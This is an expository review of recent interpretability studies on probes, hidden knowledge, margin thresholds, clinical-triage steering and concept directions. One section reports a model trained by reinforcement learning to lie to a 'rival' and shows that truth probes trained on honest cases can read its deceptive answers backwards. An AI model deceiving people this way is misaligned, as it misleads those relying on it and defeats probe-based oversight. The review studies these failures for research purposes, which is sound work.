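The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but it gave every answer a probability below 0.5. As a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold, it would have rejected both correct answers.

The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct each answered every question once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and another 1,000 times by random sampling. If the correct answer never came up, as happened for 64 per cent of questions, Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list of candidate answers. Another language model compared the candidates with the correct answer, and a human check found that model more than 99 per cent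 accurate.

The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama, whose small gap is explained by P(True). P(True) was the best external score every time, so the models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to write.

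For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the answer from the answer key above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 0.01. These figures are sensitive to labelling errors, since one wrong label can decide whether a question counts.

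The training data leaves some doubt about what the probe learned. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, using the model's own answer as the correct example and an unusual sampled answer as the incorrect one. They chose this design so that the probe would learn to compare answers to the same question instead of recognising which questions the model can answer. But the correct answer in the training data was therefore always the model's preferred answer, so the probe could have learned to detect that preference. The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples are good evidence against this, because a probe for the model's preferred answer should have ranked them near the bottom.

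Better ranking improved output accuracy only slightly. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 per cent. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent, but adding them requires the answer key. They selected among finished answers and did not try to correct errors by steering the model.

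Models may be able to produce some of this knowledge if prompted differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models without reading their internal states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as *known* if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. For example, a model might be able to name the club where Oasis played its first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at that club.

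GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent without written reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The gap between encoded and known facts is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks but as known only if it passes all four. Still, the results suggest that a wrong answer to one question is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact, and that a better prompt can sometimes be used instead of a probe.

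### A model that always says yes

Information can also reach the model's output scores but get lost in the last step, when the model turns those scores into a word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear case in a logic task. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50 per cent.

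A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. They then looked at the difference between the model's own scores for its two possible answers, which they call the *margin*:

m = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

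If the model must choose between these two words, it answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. The margin requires no probe or training, yet it ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information the probe found was therefore present in the output scores.

A model can rank most valid conclusions above invalid ones and still answer many questions wrong. Suppose, for example, that three valid conclusions have margins of 5, 4 and 3, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.5, 2 and 1. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But all six margins are above zero, so the model answers "YES" every time and is right half the time. If we move the threshold from 0 to 2.5, it gets five of the six right.

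In the real model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, left the ranking largely intact, and raised accuracy to about 82 per cent.

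The larger models in the same family failed less often, and for another reason:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice of "YES" or "NO", accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

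The 8B model's free-form accuracy was lower than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO", not because of a problem with its threshold.

To test whether the threshold explains behaviour more generally, Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In 90 configurations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. The explanation failed when they used arbitrary letters, with "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. In one such configuration, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, and moving the threshold can't correct that.

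When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still identify valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, apparently because many of the edited sentences are less plausible in themselves. The evidence that the model checks the conclusion against the premises comes mainly from edits that swapped two roles but kept the same words, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

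### Whether a threshold explains the factual gap

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their experiments support this for logic problems whose premises are in the prompt, but recalling a fact from training is a different task. A shifted threshold cannot by itself explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The probe also outperformed P(True), which is close to the yes/no margin.

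The size of the gap on factual questions may depend on how the prompt was worded. The P(True) prompt told the model to reply with "A" for a correct answer or "B" for an incorrect one, and the logic experiments show that letter labels can disrupt a model's ranking. In the Volvo example, four of the six answers had a P(True) above 0.9, and two of those were wrong. Using ordinary words as labels might have narrowed the gap. Testing this would take little compute, because it requires only the model's output probabilities.

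Probes can also find information that the margin lacks. In a second task, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it had ended at a given position. They chose false positions that could be recognised only by following the moves. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For longer paths, both were close to chance (0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe), so there was little for either method to recover. On the logic problems, a probe also corrected 63.4 per cent of the 4B model's 82 errors. In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin is small.

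The comparison is harder when models write longer answers. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict whether they were correct. A classifier using only ten simple features of the written text, such as its length and whether it was complete, matched or beat the probes. Many wrong answers were fragments, which could be identified from the text alone.

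### Whether correct answers rest on stable states

A model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked whether internal states can help to predict this. They put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 models in the original wording and in versions with a different phrasing, format, context or language. For each version they recorded the state just before the answer, and they removed any shift that the change caused for all questions alike. The stability of an item is roughly

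stability = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the distance that its state moved, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If rewording a question moves the state as far as switching to another fact would, d is 1 and the stability is 0.5. For factual questions in Qwen2.5-7B the average was 0.407, which corresponds to a drift of about one and a half times the distance between two facts.

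Shi and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in the original wording and tested the model on reworded versions they had not used to measure stability. Accuracy was 83.8 per cent for the more stable items and 66.3 per cent for the less stable ones. Familiar facts may be both more stable and easier to recall, so this difference does not show that stability causes correct answers. Adding drift to a classifier that already used the model's identity, the kind of fact and the type of rewording raised its AUROC for predicting a changed answer by only 1.2 points.

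Larger, more accurate models did not always have more stable internal states. Qwen2.5's average accuracy rose from 0.784 at 14B to 0.811 at 32B, while its stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how stable the internal state behind each answer is.

Shi and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether these states affect the answer. They copied the state from the original question into the run on a reworded version. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the correct answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they copied the state from another question of the same kind. Halfway through the model, the rates were 38 and 36 per cent. The late states clearly control the answer, but they are so close to the output that they may hold little more than the word the model is about to write. The same patch could presumably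 transfer a wrong answer just as well. The accuracy comparison included only questions the model initially answered correctly, so it also doesn't show whether stable states make false answers equally persistent.

A probe of a model's internal representations can be right when the model's written answer is wrong, or wrong when the written answer is right. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request would require each of three things: information from outside the model, further processing of that information, and an action that changes something, such as a booking. On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked to name the labels after seeing four examples, the same models were right 54 to 69 per cent of the time. For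 Llama 3.1 8B, only the probe was right on 29.6 per cent of the requests, and only the written labels were right on 3.6 per cent.

This comparison favours the probes because they learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples instead of four. Classifiers given only the text of the requests also reached 83 to 86 per cent, so much of the probes' success did not require a language model's internal states. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was clearer on requests with misleading wording, where they scored 58 to 62 per cent against 36 to 39 per cent. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

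### Truth probes without an answer key

Researchers would most like to use a truth probe on questions whose answers they cannot check, but they have to train it on questions whose answers they know. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe that is perfect on the known questions can still fail to track the truth on the others.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true number and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could be detecting either. If it detects the required answer, it will rank the true numbers in reverse when the model answers a rival, because the two are then always opposite.

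Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained on ally cases then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival cases. The information was still present, because a second probe, trained on ally and rival cases with true labels for both, scored 1.000 on the same internal states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new labels. The correct number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only have detected a copy of it.

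It is hard to predict how a probe trained only on ally cases will perform on rival cases. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret number, such probes did follow the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same rival cases in Llama-3.1-8B. One scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, although both had been perfect on ally cases with the same prompt. More testing on ally cases would not have revealed the difference.

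*Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar with ordinary factual questions. It trained a truthfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then tracked the unchanged probe's reading after the user had replied. The reading moved with the answer that the model kept. Although the probe was trained on labels for truth, its output in these conversations depended at least partly on which answer the model had settled on.

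Without an answer key, a high probe reading is evidence only that the model's internal state resembles the states that accompanied correct answers in the labelled data. How useful this is depends on the labelled data. In the example with 1,000 questions, a probe trained only on the 700 the model answered correctly may simply be decoding the answer the model is about to give. A probe that also identifies the correct answers to held-out questions from the 300 the model got wrong has passed a test that such a decoder would fail. It may still fail on another subject, and its accuracy there is unknown until someone checks it against known answers.

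Even a probe that ranks new answers well does not provide a threshold for separating correct answers from wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues could use the median because they knew that half of their conclusions were valid, but nobody knows that share for questions without an answer key. Researchers can use such a probe to decide which answers to check first, but not to work out how many are false.

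## Clinical triage: hazards detected inside, errors left uncorrected

If a probe can show that a model is about to miss something, changing the model's internal state might correct the answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two language models 400 short patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. In one model, a linear probe separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. None of the four methods they tried for changing the model's computation corrected more than a quarter of the missed hazards.

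An intervention can also make right answers wrong. Here, a *correction* is a hazard that the model missed before the intervention and flags after it, and a *disruption* is one that it flagged before and misses after. Random variation between runs produces both, even without an intervention. Suppose a model has a 45 per cent chance of flagging each hazard on every run, and it flags 65 of 144 hazards in the first. In the second, we should expect it to flag about 36 of the 79 it missed and to miss about 36 of the 65 it flagged, which would count as 36 corrections and 36 disruptions.

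### The gap between the probe and the answers

Basu and colleagues told the model that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message or note, and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend an action. Three physicians had labelled each case. A program searched the model's reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as missed if it found none. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 45 per cent of the hazards and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign cases. For the probe, the researchers averaged the internal states over all positions in the prompt and fitted a linear classifier at each of the model's 28 layers, with the best result at layer 23.

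The probe was right on 96 per cent of the cases and the model on 70 per cent, a gap in accuracy of 26 percentage points. The paper describes a gap of 53 points between what the model knows and what it does, but it gets that figure by comparing two different measures. The first, 98.2 per cent, is the probe's AUROC, which describes how well it ranks cases. The second, 45.1 per cent, is the share of hazards that the model flagged.

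The scoring program also accounts for part of the gap. It did not recognise advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is a natural way to answer a care coordinator. When Basu and colleagues refined the program, the share of hazards detected rose from 45 to 73 per cent, with no change to the model. For about half of the 79 missed hazards, then, the model had apparently recommended action in wording that the original program did not recognise.

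*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found a similar effect in six frontier models on another triage test. On the four vignettes behind that test's headline result, the models seemed to recommend too little urgency in 50 per cent of free-text answers, compared with 21 per cent when they had to choose a letter for the same input. In all of the apparent free-text misses, the model recommended seeking care the same day.

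### Telling hazards apart from sources

The cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hazards made up 132 of the physician's cases but only 12 of the real messages. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising who wrote the text. If it called every physician-written case a hazard, it would catch 132 of 144 hazards (0.917) and raise a false alarm on 68 of 256 benign cases (0.266). For a classifier that only answers yes or no,

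AUROC = (1 + share of hazards caught − share of false alarms) / 2 = (1 + 0.917 − 0.266) / 2 ≈ 0.83

This rule would also be right on 80 per cent of the cases, which is better than the model's own answers.

The same problem has been found in medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from two hospital systems, in which 34.2 and 1.2 per cent of the images showed pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems separately. Another network identified the hospital system from the image more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

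Basu and colleagues report the models' answers separately for each source, but not the probe's results. Its overall score is so high, however, that we can work out roughly how badly it could have done within each source. An AUROC counts pairs of one hazardous and one benign case, and there are 36,864 such pairs:

| Hazardous case | Benign case | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 8,976 | 24% |
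| Physician-written | Real message | 24,816 | 67% |
| Real message | Physician-written | 816 | 2% |
| Real message | Real message | 2,256 | 6% |

With an AUROC of 0.982, the probe ranked about 680 pairs wrongly. Even if all these errors were among the pairs of physician-written cases, the probe would have ranked 92 per cent of those pairs correctly, so the source confound can't explain the whole result. But if all the errors were among the pairs of real messages, it would have ranked only 70 per cent of those correctly. These limits are approximate because the score comes from cross-validation, which uses different probes to score different parts of the data. The uncertainty is greatest for the real messages, which are closest to actual use and include only 12 hazards.

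A probe can also separate hazards from benign cases within one source without showing that the model has assessed the danger. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the earliest layer tested. An average over positions at that depth contains little more than which words occur in the text, so the names of drugs and symptoms may have been enough to separate the cases. Basu and colleagues do not report results for a classifier that uses only the words or for a probe on an untrained network, either of which would show how much the model's later processing adds. The probe results alone therefore do not support their conclusion that the model "knows" about the hazards it misses.

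### Four attempts to correct the errors

Basu and colleagues tested the first method on Steerling-8B, a model designed to be easy to edit, and the others on Qwen. The strength is the number they multiplied a vector of length 1 by before adding it to the state.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
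| Switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Set sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
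| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Steerling-8B passes part of its computation through a concept bottleneck of 33,732 named concepts. It multiplies each concept's vector by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. A user can overwrite any weight. For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts most closely linked to that kind of hazard, excluding the case itself from the selection, and set their weights to values from 0 to 1. They tested the effect on the physician-written hazards, of which the model had detected 47 and missed 85.

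The best of these settings was 0, which turns the hazard concepts off. If the concepts worked as their names suggest, turning them off should make the model miss more hazards, not fewer. Turning off random concepts corrected even more errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. The hazard concepts seem to have little influence even when left on. More than 99.9 per cent of all weights were below 0.01, and the average weight of the selected concepts was 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones.

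Many of the answers may have changed because of random sampling, not the concept edits. The baseline answers were sampled randomly, and the paper mentions a different procedure only for patching and the separator vector. If Steerling-8B flagged every physician-written hazard with the same probability, a second sample without any intervention would give about 30 corrections and 30 disruptions. Turning off random concepts gave 26 and 29. Basu and colleagues do not report a second unedited run, which would have measured this effect directly. On the real messages, the model flagged a third of the hazards and a third of the benign cases, so it had hardly any ability to detect hazards for an edit to improve.

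**Sparse autoencoder features.** Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which only a few should be active at once, on layer 14 of Qwen. They found 3,695 features that were significantly associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average values from cases where the model had detected a hazard. Neither setting the features to these values nor doubling the values changed the model's classification of any hazard.

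They trained this autoencoder on only 62,662 token states from the same 400 cases, fewer than four per feature. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 40.96 million tokens, about 650 times as many, to train autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 and Llama models. The triage autoencoder was also not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active per token, compared with 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for newer Qwen models. Because the two sources contained such different shares of hazards, many of the 3,695 features may simply distinguish invented vignettes from real messages.

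Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That is possible, but an effect of exactly zero is odd when even a random vector at strength 1 changed 14 classifications in the same model. A programming error that kept the edit from reaching the running model would give the same result. The usual safeguard is to run the same code with an edit known to work, and the paper reports no such check.

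Autoencoder features can steer other Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders for three Qwen3 instruction-tuned models and used selected features to make the models refuse requests. Basu and colleagues trained their own autoencoder because they found none for Qwen 2.5 7B. The website Neuronpedia now lists one by Chanin, *Qwen2.5 7B IT SAE*, with about 65,000 features at layer 20, so others could repeat the test with it.

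Basu and colleagues used the logit lens to track six words, including "911", "emergency" and "ambulance", at the last position of the prompt. Even at the final layer, the average rank of these words was 13,380 for detected hazards and 16,370 for missed ones, out of 152,064 tokens. This is weak evidence about hazard detection, because the state at that position predicts the first word of the reply, and even a reply that recommends an ambulance rarely begins with that word.

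The ranks for detected and missed hazards differed most clearly at layer 22, so they intervened there. Their "activation patching" does not copy a state from another run, as the term usually means. It adds a vector:

d = (average state for detected hazards − average state for missed hazards) / length of that difference

The last method, the separator vector, applies the same formula at layer 23, where the probe worked best. The two methods add almost the same kind of vector at neighbouring layers, so their similar results are not independent evidence about two different techniques.

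This vector separates hazards that the model flagged from hazards that it missed, with an AUROC of 0.814. It also differs from the vector that separates hazards from benign cases. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The experiment did not test steering along the direction of the probe with the AUROC of 0.982.

### How far the steering results can be trusted

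The separator vector gave the best result, but Basu and colleagues calculated it from the same 65 detected and 79 missed hazards on which they tested it. A vector fitted to particular cases usually works better on them than on new ones, so 19 corrections is probably an overestimate. They had avoided this problem in the concept experiment by leaving out each case in turn.

The original scoring program also decided which hazards went into which group. Since about half of the "missed" hazards were apparently flagged in words the program didn't recognise, the vector may partly represent the difference between phrases like "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider". Steering along the vector could then produce a correction just by changing the wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the program doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but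 a change in wording could still count as a correction.

The detected and missed groups come from sampled answers, but the steered runs for patching and the separator vector used greedy decoding, and changing the decoding method can change an answer without any steering. At strength 1, patching, the separator vector and the random vector changed 12, 10 and 14 answers, each with as many corrections as disruptions. This is the pattern to expect if most of the changes came from the switch to greedy decoding. An unsteered greedy run on the same cases would show whether they did.

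The direction of the vector seems to matter at higher strengths. At strength 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10 hazards, while the random vector had a net loss of 6. Basu and colleagues did not run a random vector at strength 10 because they had reached their four-hour computing limit, so the highest result has no matched control.

The paper's most important omission is how many of the 256 benign cases the steered model flagged as hazards. The correction and disruption counts include only hazards, so a model that answered "call 911" to every message would correct all 79 errors and disrupt nothing. The steering vector points from missed to flagged hazards, so it could push the model toward flagging every message. At strength 10, it raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but without the figure for benign cases, we can't tell whether the model became better at triage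 or just more cautious.

### Fixed vectors also fail on medical exam questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) avoided several of these problems. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA ten times each, with written reasoning. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of its ten attempts.

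Overthinking was much harder to decode than the triage hazards. A probe distinguished it from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common class. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct attempts with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

Liu built steering vectors from the training questions and tested them on 1,273 new questions. None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy. They included separate vectors for different kinds of error, the probes' own directions, edits to several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. Vectors matched to the kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed it by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

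The edits changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but they introduced about as many errors as they corrected, or more. Liu also used the same code to steer refusal. In the best setting, refusals on 50 borderline requests rose from 4 to 9, while steering in the opposite direction had no clear effect. This control is small, but it makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the failure on exam questions.

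As a possible cause, Liu proposes that the direction for overthinking overlaps with directions that the model needs in order to answer at all. The proposed measure, the *specificity ratio*, compares the vector v for one kind of error with the average vector u for three kinds:

specificity ratio = ‖v − (part of v that lies along u)‖² / ‖v‖²

A ratio of 1 means that v is orthogonal to the average direction, and 0 means that v lies entirely along it. The ratio for overthinking was 0.119, so 88 per cent of the squared length of v lay along the average direction. The ratio for refusal, which did respond to steering, was 0.999.

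These two values are not quite comparable. The overthinking vector is one of the three that make up the average, so some overlap is inevitable, but the refusal vector is not. When Liu included refusal, its ratio fell to 0.851 and the overthinking ratio rose to 0.335. A low ratio also shows only that different kinds of error have similar vectors, which is not enough to establish that these vectors interfere with the computation of correct answers.

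Removing the direction provides better evidence of interference. When Liu removed the overthinking direction from the state, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Removing random directions instead, in a test of ten on 300 of the questions, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and none lowered it as much. The overthinking direction therefore carries something the model uses. Liu points out that this could be a necessary part of correct reasoning rather than a separate error signal that overlaps with it. Liu has only refusal and overthinking to compare, and so treats the ratio as a possible warning sign to test in future work, not as an established predictor of whether steering will succeed.

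### Failed edits and usable information

Basu and colleagues say their results suggest "fundamental limitations of inference-time representation-level steering", meaning edits made while the model runs. Their experiments show only that these particular edits, mostly at one layer and in one direction, corrected few errors in two models. They did not test training methods that change the model's weights, and they suggest that editing several layers at once might work better.

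Liu found some improvement with a more flexible edit, in which a small neural network at layer 16 learned to move states associated with overthinking towards the average state for correct answers. Unlike a fixed vector, the network could change each state differently. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8 to 69.7 per cent (p = 0.025). The gain is modest, and Liu's unedited baseline varied between 64.0 and 67.4 per cent from run to run, so the result needs repeating. But it is some evidence that other edits may work where fixed vectors failed.

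The information a probe reads can be useful without editing the model, even when steering with it fails. In the triage study, a program that followed the probe and ignored the model's answers would have classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, compared with 281 for the model. Because of the source confound, 385 is too high an estimate for real messages. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a monitor that sends suspicious cases to a human.

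Liu tested this kind of use with a probe for correct answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, better than five measures of uncertainty taken from the same single run. When the model withheld the 40 per cent of answers with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher. Using the probe to choose among ten sampled answers gave 70.7 per cent accuracy overall, while a majority vote over the ten, which does not use internal states, gave 72.7 per cent. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, although the changed prompt lowered its accuracy.

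*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for such uses. It argues that interpretability can have practical value without correcting a model's output, though it does not address the triage study directly. It defines an *actionable* finding as one that informs or guides a decision serving a goal outside interpretability. Deciding when to trust an answer, or when to pass a case to another system or a person, meets this definition. The triage probe could therefore be actionable even if no edit based on it ever worked.

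Orgad and colleagues also say that accuracy alone is not enough for a probe or a steering method. A method should be compared with simpler alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and an edit should leave unrelated behaviour intact. They acknowledge that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats those alternatives. In the triage study, Basu and colleagues tried a safety reminder in the prompt only on Steerling-8B, and results for benign cases are missing, so the effect on other behaviour is unknown. Prompting doesn't always help. None of the ten prompt variants that Liu tried reliably improved accuracy, and asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

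A triage monitor would need testing on real messages, where hazards are rare. In the real half of the triage data, 60 of every 1,000 messages contained a hazard. At that rate, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of hazards and raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of benign messages would flag 54 hazards and 94 benign messages per 1,000. Whether the monitor helps depends on what staff do with those 148 alarms, and Orgad and colleagues argue that claims about such benefits generally require studies with the people who would use the system.

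## Concept directions: detecting a concept compared with steering by it

The vector that steered the triage model was different from the one that detected hazards, so that study could not show whether one direction can both detect and steer. A fair comparison scores a single concept direction on both tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Its linear probes were among the best detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 out of 2 at steering.

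### How the benchmark scores the two tasks

For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses. Most of the methods learn a direction from these examples. Because different models wrote the two sets, a detector could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a text. The test set reduces this problem by adding harder negative examples, also written by GPT-4o-mini, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about banking, one might be a text about a river bank.

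In the detection test, each method scores every token of a passage and combines the token scores into one passage score. The benchmark reports the AUROC of the passage scores.

In the steering test, the researchers add the direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the internal state while the model answers ten everyday instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. The model writes up to 128 tokens for each, in free-running generation. Another language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

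score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with 0 on any of the three scores 0, as when a model repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question. The score depends heavily on the steering strength α, because stronger steering makes the model follow instructions less well. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

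### Good detectors that steer badly

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
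| LoReFT (a form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 |

The *difference in means* is the average state on texts with the concept minus the average state on texts without it. Wu and colleagues fitted it and the probe to the same examples and added both to the state in the same way. The difference in means detected concepts about as well as the probe but steered more than twice as well.

Prompting gave by far the best steering. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. This method had no strength setting to tune, while each steering vector used the best of 14 strength settings. The benchmark does not test situations in which a prompt might fail, such as when a user tries to override it. Resistance to such attempts is one reason researchers are interested in steering.

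A single direction can still be good at detection and steering. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1's direction both to detect a concept and, when added to the model's state, to make responses containing that concept more probable. It matched the best detectors, and its steering score came close to that of prompting on the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698 at layer 10), though not on the larger one. They trained the supervised steering vector only to steer, by making the right responses more probable, yet it had the lowest steering score of all.

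The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used word counts instead of the model's internal states reached 0.914. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be the vocabulary of the text the model has just read. Steering along a direction that detects those words won't necessarily make the model write them.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods above need labelled examples of a concept. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled states. It has an encoder, which turns a state h into a long list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the state from them:

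fᵢ = σ(h · eᵢ + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each fᵢ is the activation of one *feature*. The function σ sets small values to zero, and c is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many features being active at once. This penalty is meant to make each feature correspond to one recognisable concept, because a typical text involves only a few of the many concepts a model can represent. An automated system writes a short label for each feature based on the texts on which it is active.

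Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which the feature adds to the rebuilt state. Wu and colleagues used eᵢ for detection and dᵢ for steering. The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the state, so nothing in the training requires dᵢ to change the model's output in any particular way.

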